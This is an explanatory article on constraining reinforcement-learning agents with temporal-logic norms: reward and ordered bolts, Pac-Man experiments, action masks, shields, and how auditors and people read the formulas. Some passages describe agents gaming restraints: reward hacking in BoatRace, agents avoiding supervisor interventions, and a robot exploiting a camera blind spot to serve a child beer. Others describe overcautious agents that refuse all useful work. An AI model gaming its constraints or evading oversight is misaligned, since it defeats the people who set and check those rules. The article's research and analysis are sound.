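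With penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload, the merchant unloaded when bandits attacked it in the first dangerous area and went around the second. A penalty of 50 for reaching the market after sunset made it take a shorter and less profitable route. These demonstrations were small, using one map and 5,000 practice runs for each set of norms. The game also made the norms easier to follow by giving the merchant little opportunity to procrastinate. It could not turn back, and in the test with the bandits the researchers forced it to keep moving towards the market.

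### Ordered bolts

Neufeld and colleagues had found their penalties by trial and error, which becomes difficult when norms conflict. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (IJCAI 2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculate the penalties instead. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent has several separate scores to improve. Each norm has its own score, and so does the agent's task.

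For a policy π, let T(π) be the expected reward from the task and Cᵢ(π) the expected count of violations of norm i, both with the usual discount on later events. A normative bolt with penalties r₁, …, r_N makes the agent maximise

T(π) − r₁C₁(π) − … − r_N C_N(π)

With an ordered bolt, the authority ranks the norms but doesn't set the penalties. The ranking is strict, or lexicographic. The selection keeps the policies with the lowest violation count for the top norm, then from these the ones with the lowest count for the next norm, and so on down the list, with performance on the task considered last. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy that survives this selection a prioritised compliance policy, and prove that one always exists.

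The penalties then have to be large enough to make the agent prefer such a policy. The calculation starts with convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that finds every policy that would be best under some choice of penalties. This set of policies is called the convex hull. One policy π* in it respects the ranking. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, then finds the penalties with the smallest sum for which

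T(π*) − Σ rᵢCᵢ(π*) ≥ T(π) − Σ rᵢCᵢ(π) + ε

holds for every other policy π in the hull, where ε is a small positive margin. According to Theorem 4, every policy that is optimal under these penalties is a prioritised compliance policy.

This result is stronger than anything the original bolt offered on compliance, because it connects the optimum to the rules themselves and not just to a sum of rewards. It still holds only for an agent that reaches the optimum. Such an agent also minimises a discounted count of violations, which can favour late violations over early ones. At γ = 0.9, a single violation at the start of a run counts as 1, while two violations ten and eleven steps later count as a total of 0.66. A policy that waits and then breaks a norm twice would therefore rank above one that breaks it once immediately.

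Calculating the penalties also takes a lot of computation. The hull can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state, which is about 95 trillion with five actions and only 20 states. Every additional norm enlarges the problem because the states include the automaton states. Value iteration also uses the environment's transition probabilities, so whoever computes the penalties needs a model of the environment, even though the agent can learn without one.

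### The merchant's two norms

In the main test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second norm was to stay out of dangerous areas. The only road to the market passed through one such area, so the norms conflicted. The merchant could avoid a second dangerous area further on, but the route through it offered more resources. After 10,000 practice runs, the merchant crossed the first area, went around the second and reached the market in time, as the ranking required.

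The calculation gave a penalty of 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering danger, although avoiding danger is the lower-priority norm. This is probably because the merchant's own rewards already favour going to the market. The penalty for danger has to outweigh the extra resources on the second dangerous route, while the penalty for missing sunset only has to make up the difference between what the merchant earns at the market and what it loses by crossing danger once. These are the smallest penalties that work. Raising the penalty for missing sunset above 57.5 would leave the same policy optimal, because that policy already keeps violations of the sunset norm to a minimum. An auditor who saw only the two penalties could not infer the ranking of the norms, because the smallest penalties need not follow it.

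Finding these two numbers took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Simpler cases needed much less computation, and their results can be compared with the penalties the group had earlier set by hand. The computed minimum was 2.9 for the norm about danger, compared with the 5 the researchers had used, 67.7 for the norm about unloading, compared with 120, and 88.1 for the ban on cutting wood, compared with 100. The penalties found by trial and error had worked, but they were up to about three-quarters higher than necessary.

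When Neufeld and colleagues removed the norm about sunset and left only the prohibition on danger, the merchant circled near its home until the run timed out. No bolt rewarded it for delaying, so this problem differs from procrastination. Because the merchant could not go anywhere useful without breaking the rule, it complied perfectly by staying near home but was of no use to its owner. To test the duty to unload, the researchers again had to force it towards the market.

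Ordered bolts also make it easier to change the rules. Since the agent keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, the authority can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. In one run, permission to cut wood while carrying none came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and cut wood at the second. But the agent learned its estimates while following a policy suited to the old rules. Under the new rules, choosing actions from the reweighted estimates gives a policy at least as good as the old one, but not always the best one. Theorem 4 therefore does not automatically cover the agent after such a change.

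### The car that stays in the garage

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, a paper by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler for the KR conference of July 2026, argues against strict priority with an example similar to the merchant at home. Suppose a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions. The car has some chance of a collision whenever it leaves the garage and none while it stays there. Under a strict ranking, neither usefulness nor compliance with lesser norms can compensate for even a tiny increase in that chance, so the car stays parked.

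The argument applies directly to the ordered bolt, because Theorem 4 guarantees the strict ranking. In the merchant's world, outcomes are mostly certain, so an agent can often minimize its violations of the top norm and still have choices left for the norms below. In a world where outcomes depend on chance, two policies will rarely tie exactly on the top norm, so the lower norms and the task have almost no influence.

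As a replacement, Neufeld and colleagues score each finished policy with a formula that permits trade-offs:

ζ = (average score ÷ maximum score) + Σ b^w(i) · fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 when the agent never violates norm i and falls towards 0 as violations approach the maximum, w(i) is the norm's rank, and b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. At b = 10, a norm of rank 2 counts ten times as much as one of rank 1, and a hundred times as much as the score. As b grows, the formula approaches a strict ranking. To find penalties that produce a policy with a high ζ, the researchers train agents under many combinations and test the results. This makes large environments manageable, but Theorem 4's guarantee no longer applies.

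### Pac-Man with six sets of norms

The 2026 study tested the method in Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. The maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, so Pac-Man could eat up to four ghosts. The player gained 500 points for winning and 10 for each food pellet, and lost 500 for being caught and 1 for each step. The highest possible score was 1,795.

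Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms into six sets, which they call norm bases:

- Vegan: Pac-Man may not eat any ghost.
- Vegetarian: the same prohibition, with permission to eat the blue ghost.
- Hungry: Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- HungryVegan: the hungry and vegan norms together, with hungry taking priority.
- HungryVegetarian: the same conflict, with permission to eat the blue ghost, which makes it possible to satisfy both norms.
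- HungryPenaltyVegan: HungryVegan, plus a duty to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

The experiments used two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, then picks the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, in small steps. The networks received 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food, together with the state of each automaton.

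For each norm base, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They trained five policies per combination and scored them at b = 10. For the vegan norm, they settled on a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the value of a ghost. For the final test, they trained 20 new policies in each setting and ran every policy for 10,000 games. The table gives averages. "Hungry broken" is how many times per game the hungry norm was violated, and "forbidden ghosts" excludes blue ghosts wherever Pac-Man has permission to eat them.

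| Norm base | Learner | Hungry broken | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
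| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The row "None" shows how often ordinary agents, with no bolt, would have broken the norms. The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts that Pac-Man ate by more than 99.7 per cent. That is a large improvement on the method in Neufeld's 2022 paper, where penalties alone reduced the number of ghosts eaten from 0.85 to 0.14 per game in a tiny maze with one ghost.

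Both learners' scores fell by more than 40 per cent. DQN gave up 3.7 ghosts, worth about 740 points, but its score fell by only about 620 because it also won more games. Apart from the points it had to give up to follow the rule, it played at least as well as before.

Permission was harder to learn than prohibition, at least for PPO. DQN ate 1.9 blue ghosts per game, close to the maximum of two, but PPO ate only 0.7. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the chosen features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. An agent that cannot distinguish the permitted case from the prohibited one avoids both, like the serving robot that refuses everyone beer because it cannot judge age.

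### When the Pac-Man norms conflict

Under HungryVegan, the right behaviour is to eat exactly one ghost, early in the game. PPO came close, eating an average of 1.03 ghosts per game. It broke the hungry norm, which has priority, in about 4 per cent of games and ate more than one ghost in 5.6 per cent. DQN broke the hungry norm in about 41 per cent of games.

DQN ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent of games. In about half of its games, it neither ate a ghost nor broke the hungry norm, which required it to eat one. This is possible only if the score never reached 100. The hungry norm is an achievement obligation, so its violation formula stays false when its deadline does not arrive. The violation count therefore includes these games as compliant, although DQN kept both norms by playing badly. Nothing indicates that it had found a strategy. With an average score of 44, it had probably just failed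 to learn the game under two opposing penalties.

The comparison between the learners is also not quite fair, because Neufeld and colleagues appear to have tuned the penalties for HungryVegan with PPO and then reused them for DQN. But DQN also did much worse than PPO in an earlier trial with untuned penalties, so the tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Other results show how much depends on the penalties. DQN's violations of the hungry norm fell from 41 to 12 per cent when the researchers added a duty to stop for a turn, although that duty has no bearing on whether Pac-Man eats early. The researchers searched for penalties separately for each norm base, so a change in penalties is a more likely cause than the extra duty. Under HungryVegetarian, an alternative set of penalties reduced DQN's violations of the hungry norm from 17 to 8 per cent and the forbidden ghosts it ate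 from 0.21 to 0.05, while lowering its score by about 40 points. This result is better by the researchers' own formula, so their search does not reliably find the best penalties available to it.

The contrary-to-duty obligation itself caused no difficulty. DQN always stopped for a turn after eating a ghost, and PPO failed to do so about three times in a thousand games. Raising b for HungryVegetarian marginally improved compliance with the hungry norm, but the agent ate noticeably more forbidden ghosts, which supported the case against strict priority.

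Neufeld and colleagues also compared the bolts with two methods that plan with an abstract model of the game. Under the vegan norm, agents using those methods still ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game, more than either DQN or PPO with a bolt. Under the vegetarian norm, all four results were between 0.02 and 0.05. The bolts required more practice games but no hand-written model of the maze.

### Learning from the screen

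In another experiment, DQN received two successive greyscale frames of the game instead of a list of features. It still learned the vegan norm, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game. Under the vegetarian norm it ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, about twice as many as with features, because ghosts turn pale when Pac-Man can eat them, which makes their colours hard to distinguish. Under the hungry norm it failed to eat in time in 14 per cent of games and won only 65 per cent, though the best trial matched the agents that used features.

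Training from images with the conflicting norms produced no policies good enough to report. The penalty for eating a ghost comes immediately, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, long after the decisions that caused it. The learner had trouble connecting the late penalty with its cause.

The images replaced only the agent's view of the game. The program still gave the automata correct labels, and Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that assuming correct labels may be unrealistic outside a game.

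### Would the penalties hold for a stronger learner?

A modern learning algorithm can evidently learn a handful of explicit norms, including exceptions and duties that apply after a violation, and follow them in a game with far more states than the cocktail party. The remaining failures come mostly from imperfect learning, such as confusing two ghosts or not connecting a late penalty with its cause, and more capable learners should make fewer of them. Even so, 0.009 ghosts eaten per game comes to about 1,800 over the 200,000 test games, a rate that is excellent for Pac-Man but would be alarming if each ghost were a pedestrian. Some of these may have been accidents, as in Neufeld's earlier work, where Pac-Man sometimes ran into a ghost just as it swallowed the power pellet.

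The games give an agent almost no opportunity to get around a norm. Pac-Man has five actions, and it can harm a ghost only by eating it, which the program detects every time. The researchers also use the same formulas to train the agents and to measure compliance, so behaviour that the formulas miss would not appear in the results. The experiments were not designed to look for agents that game their norms, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls "norm avoidance".

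The penalty calculation for ordered bolts compares the chosen policy with every policy in the convex hull. If the model of the environment is right, the penalties work however capable the learner is, because it cannot find a better way of breaking the norm than those already considered. The search in the Pac-Man study scales to large environments, but it compares only the policies that DQN or PPO reached within 20 million training steps. A stronger learner might therefore find a policy that gains enough reward from breaking a norm to outweigh the same penalty.

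In Pac-Man, an authority could address this worry by setting a penalty larger than the whole range of possible scores. But few tasks outside games have a known maximum, and very large penalties cause other problems. In the Pac-Man search, setting the penalty for eating ghosts too high led to more violations of the hungry norm, which had priority. If an agent can't rule out an accidental violation, a large enough penalty makes it avoid the task altogether, like the car that stays in the garage.

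## Does forbidding actions work better than rewarding compliance?

A preemptive bolt removes forbidden actions from the agent's options and leaves the reward unchanged, which avoids the problem of setting penalties. De Giacomo, who helped invent the original bolt, developed the preemptive version with Giovanni Varricchione, Natasha Alechina and others, mostly at Utrecht University. The group published a short workshop paper in 2023 and a full account at the 2024 AAAI conference, where they renamed the method pure-past action masking.

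### One formula per action

A preemptive bolt consists of a set of fluents and one formula for each action. An action is available exactly when its formula is true of the history so far. The formulas use a logic that describes the present and earlier steps. "Yesterday φ" (Y φ) means that φ held at the previous step, and "φ since ψ" (φ S ψ) means that ψ held at some step and φ has held at every step after it. "Since" can be used to define P, which means "now or at some earlier step".

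At the cocktail party, Varricchione and colleagues restrict only the action "serve". For guest 1, the condition is

at₁ ∧ [(holdingFood ∧ ¬P servedFood₁) ∨ (holdingDrink ∧ ¬P servedDrink₁ ∧ (¬minor₁ ∨ ¬holdingAlcohol))]

The robot must be beside guest 1. It must also hold either a snack, if the guest has not had one, or a drink, if the guest has not had one and is not a minor about to receive alcohol. The full formula joins the conditions for all guests with "or". Suppose guest 1 is a child, guest 2 is an adult, and the robot serves whenever it can:

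| Moment | Robot's situation | P servedDrink₁ | P servedDrink₂ | "Serve" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | beside guest 1 with a beer | false | false | unavailable |
| 2 | beside guest 2 with the beer | false | false | available |
| 3 | beside guest 2 with a coke | false | true | unavailable |
| 4 | beside guest 1 with the coke | false | true | available |
| 5 | beside guest 1 with biscuits | true | true | available |

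The host's rule was that each guest gets exactly one drink, but the mask only enforces at most one. It stops the robot from serving a second drink, but whether the robot serves the first depends entirely on its reward for deliveries. Better formulas would not fully solve this. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) studied "guards", functions that restrict a system's next step based on its history, and showed that no guard can perfectly enforce an obligation that has no deadline. A guest without a drink may still get one later, so waiting one more step is never in itself a violation. A guard could force the robot to serve immediately, but that would also rule out later deliveries that the host would have accepted.

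### What the bolt has to remember

The bolt needs only the current fluents and the subformulas' truth values from one step ago to evaluate these formulas. P servedDrink₁ is true now if servedDrink₁ is true now, or if P servedDrink₁ was true one step ago. Likewise, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. The time a check takes therefore depends on the length of the formula, not on how long the party has lasted.

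A mask whose formulas have n subformulas adds at most n yes-or-no features to the learner's state, which multiplies the number of states by at most 2ⁿ. The automata of reward bolts can grow doubly exponentially. For n = 5, 2ⁿ is 32 and 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion, although both are worst cases. In the party example, the automata of a reward bolt had 18 combinations of states per guest. The mask needs only four, because it has to remember only whether each guest has had a drink and a snack. For ten guests, that is about a million combinations instead of 3.6 trillion. Much of this reduction comes from preventing violations and not from the logic, because the reward bolt also has to track evenings when a guest has had two drinks or a child has had a beer.

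The saving also depends on the rule. In her 2023 talk, Alechina warned that translating a rule about the future into formulas about the past can produce very large formulas.

Alechina and her co-authors proved in a 2024 paper that a learner working with the enlarged states can find the best policy that respects the mask. The matching proof for reward bolts failed because the agent could not see the fluents. The enlarged state contains the truth value of every subformula, and each fluent in a formula is itself a subformula, so minor₁ becomes one of the robot's inputs. This solves the problem, provided the formulas mention every fluent that affects what happens next. However, it gives up part of the separation between agent and authority, as did the earlier remedy of passing minor₁ to a robot with a reward bolt.

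### Mask and reward compared

Alechina and her co-authors trained two robots to serve four party guests on a 5 × 5 grid, one with a mask and one with the reward bolt from 2019. Both used the learning algorithm and settings from the 2019 experiments. In each of ten runs, the robots trained for 4,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The masked robot was quicker to learn to complete all four serving tasks and had the higher median reward. The robot with the reward bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, while the masked robot never broke them, according to the group's short summary of the work.

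If that count covers a whole run, it comes to about one violation every 24 evenings. Random exploration accounts for some of these violations, so the figure is weak evidence of how a finished policy would behave. The figure matters most for agents that have to practise in the real world, where a violation in training harms somebody. The group attributes the faster learning to the masked robot having fewer actions to try.

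A mask can also do better than a reward bolt when both agents have finished learning. In the earlier bar example, a reward bolt could make the robot that cannot see age comply only by making it refuse beer to adults too. If a mask instead removes "serve beer" whenever the guest is a minor, the list of options gives the robot the information about age that its sensors lack. The robot serves beer, worth 10 points, when that option is on the list and coke, worth 6, when it isn't. If half the guests are minors, it averages 8 points from its own task. It keeps the rule every time, adults still get beer, and the host doesn't have to set a reward.

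The group's second experiment used a reward with a known loophole. In BoatRace, an agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. Every step costs 1 point, and reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction earns 3. Stepping off a checkpoint and back on therefore earns 1 point every two steps, and an ordinary learner learned to do that. The mask allows a move west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one, and has similar formulas for the other directions. With the mask, the agent learned to sail proper laps. But the researchers knew about the loophole beforehand, and their four formulas effectively describe the right route, so the experiment does not show whether a mask would stop an unforeseen exploit.

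The formulas as printed also have a small problem. None of the four is true until the agent has passed a checkpoint, so the agent cannot make its first move unless the run starts on one.

### How a mask can run out of safe actions

The proof about masks assumes that at least one action is always available, but the definition of a preemptive bolt doesn't guarantee this. The hot-water tank example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which the Utrecht group adopted, illustrates the problem. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The controller must keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, and it must hold each new valve setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear.

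If the authority checks only one second ahead, it lets the controller open the valve at 97 litres, because the level will be at most 99 a second later. At that point, leaving the valve open could make the tank overflow, but closing it would break the three-second rule. The mistake was opening the valve, even though that broke no rule at the time. The authority should allow opening only up to 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, would bring the level to 99. Similarly, the controller must not close the valve below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away before it may open the valve again.

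Varricchione and colleagues obtained the limits of 93 and 4 "by analyzing the scenario" and wrote them into their formulas, but the printed formulas can still leave the controller with no permitted action. "Open" requires a level of at most 93 and, if the valve is closed, that it has been closed for three steps. "Close" requires a level of at least 4 and, if the valve is open, that it has been open for three steps. Suppose the controller opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 94. It can no longer choose "open", even though that would only leave the valve open, because the level is above 93. It can't choose "close" either, because the valve has been open for only one step.

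Applying the limit of 93 only to opening a closed valve removes the dead end. A newly opened valve must stay open for its three seconds, and after that it may remain open up to 97 litres. The group's software may handle this case differently from the published formulas. But the dead end is hard to spot by reading the formulas, even in a system with only two actions and one number to watch.

To prevent dead ends, the authority must identify the states that leave the agent a safe course of action whatever the environment does, and forbid every action that might lead to any other state. For the tank, this requires knowing the maximum flow rates and how long each setting commits the controller. The authority therefore needs a model of how the world responds to the agent.

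Alechina and colleagues show that, in general, checking that a guard never runs out of options requires a description of all the transitions the system can make. Their upper bound on the time this takes is doubly exponential, though simple formulas about the past are easier to check. To enforce some rules, a guard must look ahead as far as the longest path that never repeats a state. For rules that only exclude certain states, the authority can list the forbidden next states beforehand, and the guard then needs to look only one step ahead.

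Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise an earlier norm checker for examining only the next action, and instead plan a fixed number of steps ahead with a model of the environment. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a garden without stepping on a frog that moves at random. Planning two steps ahead keeps the frog safe, but the agent may never reach its target. If every plan violates a norm, their program picks the one with the lowest total penalty. When a mask forbids every action, it gives no indication of which would do the least harm, whereas the penalties of a normative bolt at least rank them.

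### Shields and their models

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes a way to calculate the safe states automatically. The authority supplies a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, both as automata. A program combines them into a game in which the environment determines what happens next, within the limits of the model, and the controller chooses an action. The program then finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does within those limits. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. Each of these states has at least one such action by definition, so the controller always has a safe action available. For the water tank, the game has 602 states, and the calculation produces the limits of 93 and 4 litres.

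This guarantee covers only worlds that fit the model, so the method counts anything the model rules out as a win for the controller. If the shield observed a water level that the assumed flow rates could not have produced, it would permit every action from then on.

Alechina and her co-authors prove that for every shield there is a mask that imposes the same restrictions. However, the proof assumes that the mask's fluents include the states of the shield's environment model, so a mask can match a shield's protection only if somebody has built that model anyway. Constructing a shield takes time doubly exponential in the length of the rule. A mask avoids this computation partly by leaving whoever writes the formulas to reason about the future. The researchers recommend masks where safety rules correspond directly to actions or where no model is available, but without a model it is hard to know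 that the mask has no dead ends.

Recent software has made the modelling easier for simulated worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a grid-world program with a single command and passes the shield's output to the agent as a mask. In one test world, the agent has a 0.1 probability of slipping sideways on tiles near lava. The shield there uses thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 instead of requiring complete safety. The tool can generate a model because the program already contains the rules of its world, and nobody has such a program for a real party.

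### What a stronger optimiser can still do

A mask blocks a forbidden action no matter how profitable it would be. If "serve" is masked, the agent can't take that action whether a delivery earns 10 points or 10 million, so the authority doesn't need to know anything about the agent's rewards.

The mask has to stay in place because an agent that never experiences the consequences of a forbidden action won't have learned to avoid it if it becomes available. A variant of the shield that corrects actions after the agent chooses them can restrain even an already trained agent that has no information about the shield.

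A mask also doesn't change the agent's incentives. The agent looks for the best policy among those the mask permits, including any the authority would have forbidden if it had thought of them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses a related case, in which a supervisor replaces some of the agent's chosen actions. Agents trained with some algorithms ignored the interventions, while others avoided, to varying degrees, those that reduced their reward. How hard an agent works against a restraint therefore depends on its learning algorithm as well as its ability.

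Such an agent can exploit wrong fluents. Suppose the host's camera recognises children only from the front. A masked robot with a beer will learn by trial and error that "serve" becomes available if it approaches a child from behind. A reward bolt with the same camera has the same weakness, since the robot loses no reward for serving a child the camera misses, but with the mask the error also makes available an action that the robot wants.

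Fluents can also be correct but update too late. For example, if two robots reach a guest at the same moment, both find that the guest has had no drink, and both serve one. *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a student thesis from Utrecht, extends masks to groups of agents, whose safety depends on coordination.

### Actions without names

The formula for "serve" works because the simulated robot has an action called "serve" and no other action that gives a guest a drink. If the designer added an action for putting things down, the robot could leave a beer on the child's table without choosing "serve". The authority would then have to notice the new action and write a second formula.

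A robot that chooses its joint torques has no single action for serving alcohol to a child. If its arm has seven joints and receives 50 commands a second, setting down a glass over two seconds takes 700 numbers. Almost any of those commands could also be part of handing the glass to an adult. To forbid the delivery, the authority would need a model of the arm to work out which torques, in which arm positions, lead to a child receiving alcohol.

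Alechina and her co-authors assume a finite set of actions and leave continuous ones to future work. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that methods for finite sets do not carry over easily to continuous actions. The survey proposes converting whatever the agent chooses into an action from a set already proved safe, but somebody still has to supply that set. *Excluding The Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and Thumm, 2024) restricts continuous actions to a smaller set that depends on the current state, mainly to spare the learner irrelevant actions. A little knowledge of the task can be enough to define this set. Neither method translates a symbolic rule, such as one about minors and alcohol, into limits on continuous actions such as torques.

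A designer can avoid the problem by building the robot in two layers, an upper one that chooses among named actions and a lower one that carries them out. A mask on the upper layer then protects the child only if the lower layer does what the names imply, without also doing something that harms the child.

Reward bolts don't have this difficulty, because they depend on what happened and not on how the agent brought it about. The same formula about minors and alcohol can train both a robot with a "serve" action and one that controls its joints, though the second may take far longer to learn. The authority has to write a mask for a particular set of actions and revise it when that set changes. Agents that act through named commands, such as language models calling software tools, are in this respect more like the serving robot than the one that controls its joints.

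## What does a symbolic specification let an auditor check?

Somebody has to write down a bolt's rules, whether it rewards, penalises or masks, so other people can examine them. Neufeld and colleagues say that many researchers want autonomous systems to follow explicit constraints partly for transparency and auditability. A robot trained on recordings of good waiters might also learn to keep beer away from children, but nobody could point to the rule in its network. With a bolt, the host of the cocktail party can show an inspector the formula □(minor₁ → ¬alcohol₁), and the definitions of the logic determine whether any given evening complies.

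The inspector needs the trace but not access to the robot's internals. The automata have to keep running after training because the robot's policy takes their states as inputs, so recording each violation takes little extra work. The record comes from the host's sensors, so it doesn't depend on what the robot reports about itself.

### Testing the rules before training

The host can test a set of rules for contradictions before any robot practises. A program joins the rules with "and", compiles the result into one automaton and looks for a path from the starting state to an accepting one. If there is none, no evening can satisfy all the rules. Suppose one host writes that guests must eat before they drink, and another that they must drink before they eat. Either rule could be followed alone, but no evening can satisfy both and still give every guest a drink and a snack. If the program finds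 a path, the host can read it as an example of an evening that follows all the rules.

The check can be slow. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, prove that the check is PSPACE-complete for a closely related logic, in which the last state of a finite trace repeats forever. Every known method for problems of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case, so a long rule book could take too long to check even if a short one is quick.

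An auditor can use the same machinery to detect rules that have no effect. Every formula has only one smallest deterministic automaton, apart from the names of its states, so two formulas mean the same thing exactly when their smallest automata match. An auditor who deleted the duty to unload from the travelling merchant's combined formula would get the same smallest automaton, and so learn before training that the duty had no effect.

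Norms that pass the consistency check may still contain a loophole. The check would pass the HungryVegan norms from the Pac-Man study, which look contradictory, because a game in which the score never reaches 100 violates neither. An auditor who read the example that the program returned could have spotted this loophole beforehand. If the norms also required the score to reach 100, the program would report a contradiction.

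Rules that are logically consistent can still conflict in a particular environment. The merchant's duties to reach the market before sunset and to avoid danger are compatible as formulas. They conflict only because of the map, which the formulas do not include. To find this conflict before training, the auditor would need a model of the environment.

### Formula, labels, weights, policy and log

A correct formula specifies which sequences of fluents count as violations. Whether the robot will serve beer to a child also depends on the labelling function, the reward weights and the learned policy. To find out whether it has already done so, the inspector checks the runtime log. Each of these items has to be examined differently.

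The inspector can test the labelling function without the robot, by showing guests of known age to the camera and counting its mistakes. This gives an error rate for the faces, angles and lighting in the test. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that object detection could supply labels from images. The meaning of an exact formula would then depend on a neural network that may be as opaque as the agent. However, the network has a much narrower task, and people can check its outputs.

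The weights show how many points the robot loses for a violation. But the inspector cannot tell whether a penalty of 50 points is large enough to deter the robot without knowing how much it can gain by breaking the rule. The weights also may not show which norm has priority.

An inspector who lacks the model that model checking requires has to rely on trials to check the policy. If the robot breaks the rule on a fraction p of evenings, the probability of no violations in n independent trial evenings is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 evenings, this falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 1 per cent. Three hundred evenings without a violation are therefore good evidence that the robot breaks the rule on fewer than one evening in a hundred, provided real evenings resemble the trials. Equally good evidence for a rate below one in a million would take about three million evenings.

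The log shows which violations the sensors detected, and when. With the original version of the bolt, it would show the first beer served to a child but not the second. A normative bolt, which resets its automata, can record both.

A log that records every violation may still not explain them. *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025) describes this problem in software testing, where a tool reports that a formula is false, perhaps with a trace, and the user has to compare the two and guess what went wrong. An automaton narrows the search by identifying the step at which the violation became certain, but it doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

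An empty log shows only that no labelled violation occurred. If the camera misclassifies a child as an adult, the log stays empty. The inspector would have to compare the log with an independent record, such as a guest list, to discover the error.

A regulator that has tested a formula and a set of sensors can reuse both on robots from different makers. But it has to examine the weights and the policy again for every robot and after every retraining, because the right weights depend on each robot's own rewards and each robot learns its own policy. With a mask, the formulas may also need a new audit if the robots' actions differ.

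### How well do people read temporal logic?

An audit of the formula is useful only if the people who write and approve it understand what it means. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications intuitive or easy to interpret, and found that none had tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the formulas. Advocates of temporal logic tend to assume that people can. Raha et al. call formulas of LTL, the logic of infinite traces from which LTLf derives, "typically easy to interpret by human users", and De Giacomo and colleagues described LTLf as an intuitive language for specifying rewards.

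*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports the first study of how people misunderstand LTL. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a research talk, and neither he or she nor most of the audience noticed. The team first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then gave the most revealing questions to 57 more students, 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and described simple things, such as three coloured lights.

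The later groups of students got 23 to 24 per cent wrong when putting a formula into English, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. Both did much worse at writing a formula for an English sentence, where the students got 47 per cent wrong and the researchers 28 per cent. Their most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". If the host of the party made this mistake, the rule about alcohol would read minor₁ → ¬alcohol₁, which applies only to the first step of the evening. The robot could then serve the child beer from the second step on without breaking the rule.

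Bolts use LTLf, which differs from LTL in how it treats the end of a trace. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad, De Giacomo and colleagues, extended the tests to LTLf. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The embedded-systems students answered questions on LTL only, and the other groups answered questions on both logics.

| Group | People | Matching a formula to a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
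| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students on a course that uses LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a symposium on LTLf, and possibly colleagues | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students after the lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The symposium attendees did worse than the students taking the LTLf course, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The students had just had lectures on the subject, while the attendees had 15 minutes during a conference and answered a random selection of the questions. Only eleven attendees said they knew LTLf in particular.

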